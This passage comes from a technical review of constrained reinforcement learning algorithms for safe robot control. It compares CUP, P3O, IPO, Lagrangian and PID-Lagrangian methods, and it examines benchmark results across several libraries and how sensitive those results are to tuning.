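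With this rule, CUP's second step moves the policy by an amount that depends on $\lambda$, whatever the predicted cost of the intermediate policy, so it is not really a projection. PCPO instead calculates how far it must move to bring the predicted cost back to the limit. If $\lambda$ is zero, CUP's second step does nothing and CUP is ordinary PPO, even if the reward step has just taken the policy over the limit. In practice, CUP is therefore also a Lagrangian method, but it alternates between reward and cost instead of combining them in a single gradient.

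### What the CUP experiments found

Yang, Ji and colleagues compared CUP with FOCOPS, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on four speed-limit tasks, Humanoid-Circle and four Safety Gym tasks. They also included PCPO on the first five tasks. CUP ended within the cost limit on all five and earned the most reward on four. On Swimmer, PCPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward but incurred two to three times the permitted cost.

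The Safety Gym runs lasted 2.5 million steps, a quarter as many as in the original benchmark. The results are averages over ten seeds, although the caption to the learning curves gives three. The cost limit is 25, and costs are in brackets.

| Task | CUP | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 23.7 (24.7) | 12.5 (34.7) | 16.2 (21.8) | 19.2 (28.2) | 21.3 (39.0) |
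| Point Button | 19.5 (26.7) | 8.4 (18.6) | 4.7 (30.4) | 5.4 (25.2) | 17.7 (69.6) |
| Car Goal | 27.4 (30.8) | 17.7 (25.5) | 19.9 (29.6) | 17.8 (23.0) | 33.0 (30.5) |
| Car Button | 12.1 (29.4) | 9.5 (19.6) | 0.4 (16.2) | 0.5 (23.2) | 5.8 (93.9) |

CUP earned the highest reward on three tasks, but its average cost exceeded the limit on Point Button, Car Goal and Car Button. The excess on Point Button is within the reported noise, but the other two are not. Under the rule that ranks any method over the limit below any method within it, FOCOPS would beat CUP on both Button tasks. CUP still did much better than CPO on those tasks, earning more reward at about a third of the cost.

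The baselines are a weak point because Yang, Ji and colleagues describe no search over the baseline settings, which are nearly the same as those in the FOCOPS paper. These settings include a learning rate of 0.01 for $\lambda$ and, for PPO-Lagrangian, a cap of 1 on $\lambda$. The cap could explain why PPO-Lagrangian ended at a cost of 54.9 on Swimmer, where the limit was 24.5, since $\lambda$ could not rise further.

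On Humanoid, the results depend a lot on who runs the baselines, even though both papers used a limit of about 20 and Yang, Ji and colleagues used the official FOCOPS code.

| Method | Humanoid reward, FOCOPS paper | Humanoid reward, CUP paper |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 4,530 | 543 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4,062 | 308 |
| CPO | 3,953 | 327 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 471 | 322 |
| CUP | – | 1,067 |

CUP beat the other methods in its own paper's comparison, but with less than a quarter of the reward that FOCOPS had earned two years earlier. Three of the competing methods had apparently failed to learn a task they were capable of learning, so we can infer little about CUP from this result.

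### Fixed penalties and barriers

P3O and IPO also build on PPO, but they replace the learned multiplier with a fixed weight. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced P3O in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It subtracts $\kappa\max(0,\text{predicted excess})$ from PPO's objective and clips the cost surrogate as well. They prove that the penalty does not change the solution of the exact update problem if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. In the two-route example, where that multiplier is 0.2, a robot trained with a weight of 0.19 would always take the short route, at a cost of 50, while any weight above 0.2 would keep the cost at exactly 25. However, the worst-case error from using the old policy's states grows in proportion to $\kappa$, so a very large weight is also a problem. The team also describes a version that raises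 $\kappa$ during each update, but found that a fixed value worked well across tasks once advantages were normalized. They report that P3O outperformed CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on Circle and Gather, with five seeds. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses P3O with a separately tuned weight for each constraint, so engineers again have to choose penalties by hand, though each only has to be large enough.

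*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) instead adds a barrier term, $\frac1w\log(d-J_C)$, to PPO's objective. The term falls towards minus infinity as cost approaches the limit, which keeps the policy slightly too cautious. For one constraint, the paper proves that this lowers the surrogate objective at the optimum by at most $1/w$. With $w=20$, the two-route robot would stop at a cost of 24.75 and give up 0.05 of its return. Raising $w$ reduces the loss but slows learning. IPO also needs a feasible policy to start from, because the logarithm is undefined for a policy over the limit. In tests with ten seeds on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and a HalfCheetah with a speed limit, IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower cost. The Lagrangian baseline matched IPO on Point-Gather but did worst on Point-Circle, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of initial multiplier and learning rate,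 both 0.01. The result shows that the baseline was sensitive to its settings, and it leaves open how IPO would compare with a well-tuned one.

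## Benchmarks that run many algorithms side by side

The FOCOPS and CUP papers reported very different Humanoid rewards for the same algorithms, so a comparison depends heavily on who runs the baselines. Teams that maintain a benchmark have less of a stake in any one method. They run many algorithms on the same tasks in one code base, but they differ in how much they tune each algorithm and how strict a cost limit they set.

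### Separate tuning for every task

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) with four tasks. Circle and Gather follow the 2017 tasks of the same names, and Reach resembles Safety Gym's Goal task. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving along a lane and incurs costs for leaving it or going too fast. The cost limit is 25 in Circle and Run, 0.2 in Gather, and 10 in Reach (25 for the ant).

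Training lasted between 3.2 million and 96 million steps, with four seeds. Gronauer tried nine settings of each constrained method on each task and kept the one with the highest return among those that met the limit, or the one with the smallest violation if none did.

TRPO-Lagrangian had the best result on 10 of the 16 tasks. On average it kept 48% of the return of unconstrained TRPO, compared with 35% for CPO and 34% for PCPO. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each met the limit on 13 tasks, and PCPO on 14.

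CPO had missed the limit almost everywhere in Safety Gym, so 13 out of 16 is a large improvement. Gronauer attributes it to reducing exploration noise, the random variation that a policy adds to its actions during training. Reducing this noise steadily towards zero let CPO meet the limit even without the failure predictor from 2017. This is plausible because random movements near a hazard can push a robot into it. But Gronauer also tuned CPO for each task, gave it a trust-region radius of at most 0.001, and switched the noise off for the final test. Choosing the best of nine settings also favours lucky runs.

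TRPO-Lagrangian did worse in Gather, where apples and bombs are rare events. It exceeded the limit by 9% with the ball and 35% with the car, while CPO stayed within the limit with all four robots.

Gronauer also ran a second Lagrangian method, PDO, which follows the baseline in the 2017 CPO paper. Unlike TRPO-Lagrangian, it adjusts its multiplier with Adam instead of plain gradient descent and has no line search. On three of the four Run tasks, PDO ended at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian ended at 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 times. Such details may partly explain why the Lagrangian baseline looked weaker in 2017 than in 2019.

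No single setting worked for all tasks, and no method kept cost within the limit throughout training. Gronauer therefore recommends testing new algorithms across a range of settings, not only the defaults.

### Speed limits and navigation

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer simulation software, added robots and tasks, and introduced the SafePO library. It compared eight constrained methods on 26 single-robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. Six are speed-limit tasks, and the other 20, which the paper groups as navigation, combine five robots with the Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks.

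OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports a similar comparison on the same six speed-limit tasks and eight navigation tasks. Each method trained for 10 million steps with its default settings and a limit of 25. The accompanying script uses five seeds. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because Ji and several colleagues worked on both libraries.

The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit.

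| Method | SafePO, speed limits (6) | SafePO, navigation (20) | OmniSafe, speed limits (6) | OmniSafe, navigation (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| CPO | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| PCPO | 6 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| CUP | 6 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

CPO met every speed limit in both comparisons but failed on most navigation tasks. Ji and colleagues link the difficulty of navigation to its random layouts, which change every episode, as in the original Safety Gym. CUP failed most severely in OmniSafe's tests, with an average cost of 174 on the harder version of Car Button.

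On some tasks, meeting the cost limit is weak evidence that a method works. On Doggo Button, no method within the limit earned more than 2% of unconstrained PPO's return, so the robot stayed safe without learning the task. On Ant Push, seven of the eight methods had no cost, and the eighth had almost none.

A few bad runs can also push an algorithm's average cost over the limit. In OmniSafe's table, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the Humanoid speed-limit task was 59.6, with a standard deviation of 117. Since cost cannot be negative, such a large spread suggests that a few runs or episodes with very high costs raised the average.

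### The same algorithm in different libraries

Ji and colleagues also ran four algorithms in several code bases on ten tasks, four for navigation and six with speed limits. They compared SafePO with Safety Starter Agents (OpenAI's code for the original Safety Gym tests) and RL-Safety-Algorithms (Gronauer's library). For FOCOPS, they used the original implementation.

They summarized each result by dividing average return, relative to unconstrained PPO, by average cost, relative to the limit. The table gives this ratio, followed by the number of tasks on which cost was within the limit.

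| Algorithm | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | Original FOCOPS code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.56 (6) | 0.27 (3) | 0.17 (5) | – |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 (5) | 0.40 (7) | 0.46 (8) | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 (7) | 0.41 (8) | – | – |
| FOCOPS | 0.52 (6) | – | – | 0.39 (6) |

CPO's ratio varied by 0.39 between libraries, more than the largest gap between algorithms within one library (0.29). TRPO-Lagrangian's ratio varied by only 0.11 between libraries.

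The ranking also changed between libraries. CPO scored higher than TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO but lower in the other two, and ranking them by the number of tasks within the limit gives the same order in each library. A researcher who tested only one library could therefore find either method better, depending on the library.

Results on the Humanoid speed-limit task differed greatly between implementations. CPO and both Lagrangian methods earned 71% or 72% of PPO's return in SafePO, but between 5% and 7% in Safety Starter Agents.

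The ratio is flawed because it rewards unnecessary caution. If two methods earn the same return, one at half the permitted cost scores twice as high as one exactly at the limit, even though both are feasible. The ratio can also hide violations. The original FOCOPS code averaged 64% of PPO's return, compared with 47% for SafePO's version, but its cost on Car Button was six times the limit.

Libraries differ in default settings, such as learning rates and network sizes, as well as in code. The table does not separate the two, so these differences need not come from coding errors. CPO's lowest ratio came from the library in which Gronauer had met 13 of 16 limits after tuning for each task. The tasks were different, but this suggests that tuning explains some of the gap. Ji and colleagues were also comparing their own library with its competitors.

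### A limit of zero

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares seven constrained methods with a cost limit of zero. The 45 experiments cover nine robots, including two robot arms and a drone. Each experiment used two seeds and ran for 6 million steps, or 30 million for the ant and a two-legged walker. All the methods build on TRPO and use the same network and a trust-region radius of 0.02, but the team tuned the settings specific to each method by hand. The comparison includes CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, but no PPO-based methods.

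In the nine Goal experiments with fixed hazards, no method reached zero cost. Averaged over the robots, the results relative to unconstrained TRPO were:

| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 49% |
| CPO | 93% | 81% |
| PCPO | 81% | 77% |

CPO earned more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian with all nine robots, but TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost with seven of them. With the ant and the one-legged hopper, CPO's cost was slightly higher than that of TRPO, which ignores cost. Two seeds are too few to support strong conclusions from such small differences. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods tend to give up reward for safety, and that CPO and PCPO tend to do the opposite, especially with complicated robots.

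A cost limit of zero especially reduces the reward of a Lagrangian method. The multiplier falls only when cost is below the limit, and cost cannot be below zero, so the multiplier keeps rising throughout training unless cost reaches exactly zero. This may explain why TRPO-Lagrangian's return with the arms was only about 30% of TRPO's, while CPO's was at least 82%.

The hazards in these experiments are also relatively easy to avoid. Unconstrained TRPO's average cost per episode ranged from 1.7 to 23.9 across the nine robots, below the usual limit of 25. The results therefore show how the methods reduce an already low cost, and may not carry over to tasks where an unconstrained robot far exceeds the limit.

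### A comparison from 2026

*CSPO* is a more recent check on these older results, although it was written to promote a new method. The team ran eleven earlier methods in OmniSafe on five speed-limit tasks and four navigation tasks. They used five seeds and a cost limit of 25, and every run lasted 10 million steps. The reported costs and returns are interquartile means over the last 100 training epochs, or 2 million steps.

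The new method, also called CSPO, modifies PPO-Lagrangian. When predicted cost is above the limit, it temporarily raises the price of cost to

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\text{predicted cost}-d}{\|b\|^2},$$

where $b$ is the gradient of predicted cost and $\alpha$, here a setting between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the correction. If cost changes little with the policy's weights, $\|b\|$ is small and the correction is strong. Suppose a policy is predicted to be 10 over the limit and $\alpha=0.3$. The price rises by 3 if the gradient has length 1, but by only 0.12 if it has length 5. In practice, the method also smooths and caps this factor.

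CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. On the four navigation tasks, it had the highest return of any method that met the limit, though sometimes by a small margin. On Car Goal, PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return than CSPO (27.7 against 27.1) but exceeded the limit, with a cost of 26.8. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS met the limit with a higher return than CSPO (2,871 against 2,008). The team used one value of $\alpha$ for the speed-limit tasks and another for navigation, but used a single set of settings for each earlier method.

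Among the penalty methods, IPO exceeded the cost limit on eight of the nine tasks, although its barrier should keep cost just below the limit. EPO, which learns its penalty with a separate network, met the limit on eight tasks and exceeded it by only 0.2 on the ninth, but it earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on seven.

The results for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO differ noticeably from OmniSafe's own table, although the library, training length and limit were the same. Costs are in brackets.

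| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, OmniSafe table | PPO-Lagrangian, *CSPO* | CPO, OmniSafe table | CPO, *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 13.0 (25.8) | 21.8 (22.0) | 20.5 (28.8) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| Car Goal | 13.3 (21.7) | 27.7 (26.8) | 25.5 (43.3) | 26.7 (27.4) |
| Point Button | 4.6 (20.8) | 9.1 (24.1) | 4.0 (40.0) | 7.0 (25.0) |
| Car Button | 0.3 (55.5) | 0.5 (25.8) | 0.8 (37.9) | 0.9 (33.3) |

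PPO-Lagrangian earned about twice as much reward on Car Goal and Point Button in the later runs as in the earlier ones, while CPO's cost fell on all four tasks. Part of the change may be due to measurement, since OmniSafe tested policies after training, while *CSPO* averaged over the last part of training. Software changes between the two sets of runs may also have contributed. CPO still exceeded the cost limit on three of the four tasks, but by much less than in the older table. It also exceeded the limit on navigation in Milosevic and colleagues' 2025 tests.

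### Results across the studies

For each method, the next table gives the number of tasks on which it met the limit, its average return relative to the study's unconstrained baseline, and its rank among the methods listed. The baseline is TRPO in Gronauer and in Zhao and colleagues, and PPO in Ji and colleagues and in OmniSafe. The last column uses direct comparisons between PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Ant, Humanoid, Hopper and the four navigation tasks.

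| Method | Gronauer (16 tasks) | Ji and colleagues (26) | OmniSafe (14) | Zhao and colleagues (9, zero limit) | *CSPO* (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13; 0.48 (1st) | 12; 0.63 (2nd) | 7; 0.40 (1st) | 0; 0.61 (3rd) | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | – | 19; 0.40 (5th) | 8; 0.32 (5th) | – | 4; higher return on 4 |
| CPO | 13; 0.35 (2nd) | 14; 0.64 (1st) | 6; 0.39 (2nd) | 0; 0.93 (1st) | 3; higher return on 3 |
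| PCPO | 14; 0.34 (3rd) | 15; 0.41 (4th) | 7; 0.31 (6th) | 0; 0.81 (2nd) | – |
| FOCOPS | – | 12; 0.40 (6th) | 6; 0.34 (3rd) | – | – |
| CUP | – | 17; 0.45 (3rd) | 7; 0.32 (4th) | – | – |

The averages are sensitive to individual tasks. In Ji and colleagues' results, CPO ranks above TRPO-Lagrangian only because of Point Push, where CPO earned 2.2 times as much reward as PPO. Without that task, TRPO-Lagrangian would lead 0.62 to 0.58.

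PPO-Lagrangian met the limit more often than any other method in both large comparisons, but ranked fifth of six on return. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO had higher returns but exceeded the limit more often. The first-order methods did not combine PPO-Lagrangian's compliance with the higher returns of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, although their own papers reported large gains.

### When simple Lagrangian methods match CPO

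How simple Lagrangian baselines compare with CPO depends on the kind of task and on how one ranks a method that violates the constraint. Summaries of this research often say that the baselines match or beat CPO.

The table below counts wins in two ways. Under the limit-first rule, a feasible method beats an infeasible one, and if both are feasible, the one with the higher return wins. There is no winner if both are infeasible or if two feasible methods have equal returns. The other count compares return alone and leaves out ties.

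| Study and tasks | Lagrangian method | Limit first: Lagrangian / CPO / no winner | Return only: Lagrangian / CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gronauer, all tasks | TRPO-Lagrangian | 10 / 5 / 1 | 12 / 3 |
| Ji and colleagues, speed limits | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 / 3 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| Ji and colleagues, navigation | TRPO-Lagrangian | 6 / 5 / 9 | 12 / 7 |
| OmniSafe, speed limits | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 / 3 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
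| OmniSafe, navigation | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 / 0 / 6 | 5 / 3 |
| Ji and colleagues, speed limits | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 / 2 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| Ji and colleagues, navigation | PPO-Lagrangian | 10 / 6 / 4 | 6 / 14 |
| OmniSafe, speed limits | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| OmniSafe, navigation | PPO-Lagrangian | 3 / 0 / 5 | 2 / 6 |
| *CSPO*, speed limits | PPO-Lagrangian | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| *CSPO*, navigation | PPO-Lagrangian | 2 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

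Under the limit-first rule, the Lagrangian method wins at least as many tasks as CPO in every row. The advantage is clearest for PPO-Lagrangian on navigation, where it wins 15 comparisons to CPO's 6. On return alone, it loses 10 to 22 on navigation. It therefore wins under the limit-first rule by meeting the limit, often with a lower return, as in the 2019 Safety Gym tests.

TRPO-Lagrangian usually gets more reward than CPO but meets the speed limits less often, so the two tie on the speed-limit tasks under the limit-first rule. On the navigation tasks, 15 of its 28 comparisons with CPO have no winner because both methods exceeded the limit.

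The summary is also wrong for some tasks. In all three studies that include PPO-Lagrangian, it earned much less than CPO on Hopper. The returns in *CSPO* were 607 for PPO-Lagrangian and 1,639 for CPO, although CPO's cost of 28.1 exceeded the limit. On Racecar Push, Ji and colleagues measured a negative return for PPO-Lagrangian, while CPO earned 94% of PPO's return at 13% of the permitted cost. CPO also did better than PPO-Lagrangian on three of Gronauer's four Gather tasks.

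Small differences can decide which algorithm wins in these counts. In SafePO, TRPO-Lagrangian loses to CPO on HalfCheetah because its cost is 1% over the limit, which is well within the noise of such experiments. The counts support the claim that Lagrangian methods are competitive with CPO, but they don't give a precise estimate of how often Lagrangian methods are better.

### Long unsafe periods behind an average

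All these rankings rely on average cost, which does not show how unsafe steps are distributed. A robot that briefly clips a hazard 25 separate times in an episode and one that drives into a hazard and stays there for 25 steps both have a cost of 25 and meet the usual limit.

The robots differ in their longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which is 1 for the first and 25 for the second. Averaging this length over episodes gives a measure of consecutive cost that can be reported alongside the total. It matters most when harm builds up over time, as when a motor overheats. If each new contact does the damage, as when a robot knocks over a vase, the first robot is more dangerous, and the number of separate violations is more informative.

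Average cost also partly hides how far an algorithm strays from the limit during training, because costs above the limit offset costs below it. Ji and colleagues sorted training costs into bands around the limit and found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO did.

*CSPO* measures how many epochs of 20,000 steps pass from the start of a violation to the return to a feasible policy. Depending on the task, the average was 5 to 26 epochs for PPO-Lagrangian, 6 to 38 for CUP, 8 to 78 for FOCOPS, and 2 to 8 for CSPO. The table leaves out CPO, so it cannot show whether CPO's recovery step restores feasibility faster than a rising multiplier.

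An algorithm can have long violations during training and still finish with an average cost within the limit. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 24.6 over the last 100 epochs, just inside the limit, but its violations lasted 26 epochs on average, or more than half a million steps. Faster recovery also does not always mean fewer unsafe policies. On Ant, CSPO recovered in about 5 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 14, but each was over the limit for about 122 epochs in total.

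## Controlled experiments on the Lagrange multiplier

Benchmarks compare whole algorithms, so they can't separate PPO's effect on PPO-Lagrangian's behaviour from that of the rule that updates $\lambda$. A few studies keep the learning algorithm fixed and vary the multiplier. In these studies, the same learner can meet a limit or miss it by a wide margin, depending on the update rule and its settings.

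### Why the standard update overshoots

Stooke and colleagues treat constrained training as a control problem, like holding a room at a set temperature. Cost is the measured quantity, $d$ is the target, and $\lambda$ is the dial. The standard update adds a multiple of the current excess to $\lambda$ each time. Starting from zero, and ignoring the rule that $\lambda$ can't go negative, this makes $\lambda$ proportional to the sum of all past excesses:

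$$\lambda_k=K_I\sum_{j\le k}\big(J_C(\pi_j)-d\big),$$

where $K_I$ is the learning rate for $\lambda$. Engineers call this integral control.

Because $\lambda$ is a sum of past excesses, it responds late. It keeps growing while cost is over the limit $d$, so it peaks just as cost gets back to $d$. The large multiplier then pushes cost well below the limit. While cost is low, $\lambda$ shrinks, and it reaches its lowest point as cost climbs back to $d$, so cost exceeds the limit again. Stooke and colleagues show a run with the four-legged Doggo robot in which $\lambda$ trailed cost by a quarter of a cycle throughout training.

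They also derive the swings mathematically, building on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr. Let $x$ be the policy's weights and $g=J_C-d$ the excess. If the weights follow the gradient of the Lagrangian continuously and $\lambda$ grows at the rate $\alpha g$, then

$$\ddot x+A\,\dot x+\alpha\,g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=-\nabla^2J_R+\lambda\nabla^2J_C.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls cost back towards the limit, and $A$ acts as friction, which comes entirely from the curvature of return and cost. For the robot with two routes, return and cost are both linear in the probability of taking the short route, so $A$ is zero and the swings never die out.

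### Proportional and derivative terms

The PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues adds two terms to the multiplier. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. At each update it computes

$$I_k=\max\big(0,\;I_{k-1}+J_C(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)+K_I I_k+K_D\max\big(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big).$$

The proportional term responds to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit, and the derivative term responds to a rise in cost, even when the cost is below the limit. The derivative term does not respond when the cost falls, so it never slows a return to safety. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ gives the standard method.

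The table shows the results of applying the standard update, a version with the proportional term (PI) and the full PID rule to the same invented sequence of costs. The cost limit is 25, $K_I=0.01$, and $K_P$ and $K_D$ are 0.02 where used. The cost before the first update was also 10.

| Update | Cost | $\lambda$, standard | $\lambda$, PI | $\lambda$, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
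| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The standard update charges the same price, 0.30, at a cost of 45 and at a cost of 15. PID charges 0.90 and 0.10. It also starts charging at update 2, while the robot is still under the limit, because cost has just doubled. At update 6 cost is exactly at the limit and no longer rising, so only the integral term is left. Without that term the price would vanish at the limit and cost would rise again. (In real training each rule would also change the costs that follow.)

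In the spring equation, the proportional term adds $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^\top$ to the friction, where $\beta$ is the term's strength. For the two-route robot, whose cost changes by 50 as the probability goes from 0 to 1, the friction rises from zero to $2{,}500\beta$. The quadratic penalty in the augmented Lagrangian provides the same friction, but it also changes the policy's objective and adds a curvature term that can counteract the friction. The derivation explains the swings, but it assumes exact gradients and a cost that must equal the limit, so it guarantees nothing for PPO on noisy data.

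### PID control in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested these rules with PPO in Safety Gym. The standard update overshot or oscillated in most environments. They then varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four runs per setting, and repeated the sweep with $K_P$ at 0.25 and 1.

On the harder Goal task with Doggo, where the cost limit was 50, a higher $K_I$ made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. But the highest values of $K_I$ also led to less reward, because the robot rarely had a steady objective to learn from. With $K_I=0.1$, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. Adding the proportional term at a moderate $K_I$ damped most of the swings and kept the reward high.

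In all four environments, the proportional term reduced cost regret for every $K_I$ below about 0.1. On Doggo's Goal task, it also reached combinations of high return and low regret that the standard update did not reach at any $K_I$. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one setting, because the standard update was also tested across a range of $K_I$ values. On Doggo's Button task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

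The team called the results a new state of the art for Safety Gym. They are only loosely comparable with the 2019 scores because the policies had a memory component and three of the four limits were higher than the original 25 (two were 50 and one was 200). The study isolates the effect of the multiplier rule on PPO, but it didn't test CPO.

### Correcting for the scale of reward

A multiplier rule that works on one task can fail on another just because the rewards are in different units. If every reward for the two-route robot were ten times as large, the best policy would be the same, but the optimal multiplier would be 2 instead of 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a cost 25 over the limit, $\lambda$ would need 80 updates instead of 8 to reach the optimal value from zero.

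Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient:

$$\text{update direction}=(1-u)\,\nabla J_R-u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C,\qquad u=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad \beta=\frac{\|\nabla J_R\|}{\|\nabla J_C\|}.$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the friction coefficient.) At $\lambda=1$, reward and cost now affect the weights equally, whatever their units. On Point Goal, the team multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Across the three scales, cost, return and $\lambda$ followed very different paths without the correction and nearly identical paths with it.

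The correction gives $\lambda$ an obvious starting value of 1. It also means that $\lambda$ no longer measures how much reward offsets one unit of cost, so values from corrected and uncorrected runs aren't comparable. One possible drawback is that $\beta$ enlarges the very small cost gradient of a nearly safe policy, along with any noise in it. The team smoothed $\beta$ over updates.

### Eight tasks and 25 fixed multipliers

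Spoor and colleagues tested how close a learned multiplier gets to the best fixed one. They used PPO with the reward-scale correction on four navigation tasks with the Point robot and four speed-limit tasks. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed values of $\lambda$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They then chose two cost limits per task and trained policies at each limit with the fixed value chosen from the sweep, the standard multiplier update, and a PID update. They used ten seeds for every configuration, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

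Plotting return against cost for the fixed multiplier values gives an empirical frontier, the highest return PPO reached at each cost. Its slope is the extra return for each extra unit of permitted cost. On Point Circle, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so tightening the limit from 100 to 50 reduces return only slightly, while tightening it from 20 to 10 reduces it a lot. On Point Button, the slope is about the same everywhere. On Hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

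Paternain and colleagues proved that the best return is a concave function of the limit, so Hopper's true frontier cannot have the shape of the measured curve. The curve shows what PPO learned, smoothed and averaged over seeds, and better policies may exist in the flat stretch. Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues found steeper frontiers on the speed-limit tasks, but they attribute this to the different scales of return and cost.

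The next table gives the average return over the last 5% of training, with cost in brackets. $\lambda^\star$ is the fixed value taken from the sweep.

| Task | Limit | $\lambda^\star$ | Fixed at $\lambda^\star$ | Standard update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Point Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
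| Point Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 5.80 (8.49) | 6.62 (9.06) | 22.34 (27.47) |
| Point Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 23.80 (25.48) | 22.83 (25.52) | 24.73 (30.84) |
| Point Button | 10 | 7.95 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Point Button | 25 | 4.33 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Point Push | 10 | 2.24 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Point Push | 25 | 0.73 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |
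| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 0.07 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Walker2d | 400 | 0.53 | 4,334 (410.2) | 3,400 (381.7) | 4,089 (417.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 4,089 (283.8) | 2,940 (315.4) | 3,366 (387.0) |
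| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 4,023 (506.3) | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) |

Among the methods that met the limit, the standard update had the highest return in seven of the 16 cases, PID in six and the fixed value in two. In the remaining case, Point Goal at 25, no method met the limit on average, though the fixed value and the standard update exceeded it by only about 0.5. The standard update met the limit in 12 cases and the other two rules in nine each.

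The suggested multiplier ranged from 0.07 to 7.95, even though the correction should bring it closer to 1. It also depended on the limit, tripling on Point Push when the limit fell from 25 to 10. The value for Hopper, 0.07, is below the smallest value in the sweep, which may explain why the Hopper policy exceeded its limit.

The fixed multiplier was a poor guide to the optimum in several cases. On Point Circle it produced a cost of 4.8 against a limit of 25, and on Ant it produced a negative average return with a very large spread between seeds. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to smoothing. Another possible reason, from theory, is that several policies with very different costs can be equally good at the optimal multiplier.

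### What the PID comparison tested

The gap between the two learned rules is largest on Point Goal with a cost limit of 10. PID's reward was more than three times that of the standard update, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. This probably has more to do with the settings than with the form of the rule. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ and no derivative term, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The standard update had a learning rate of 0.035, which is 350 times the integral gain.

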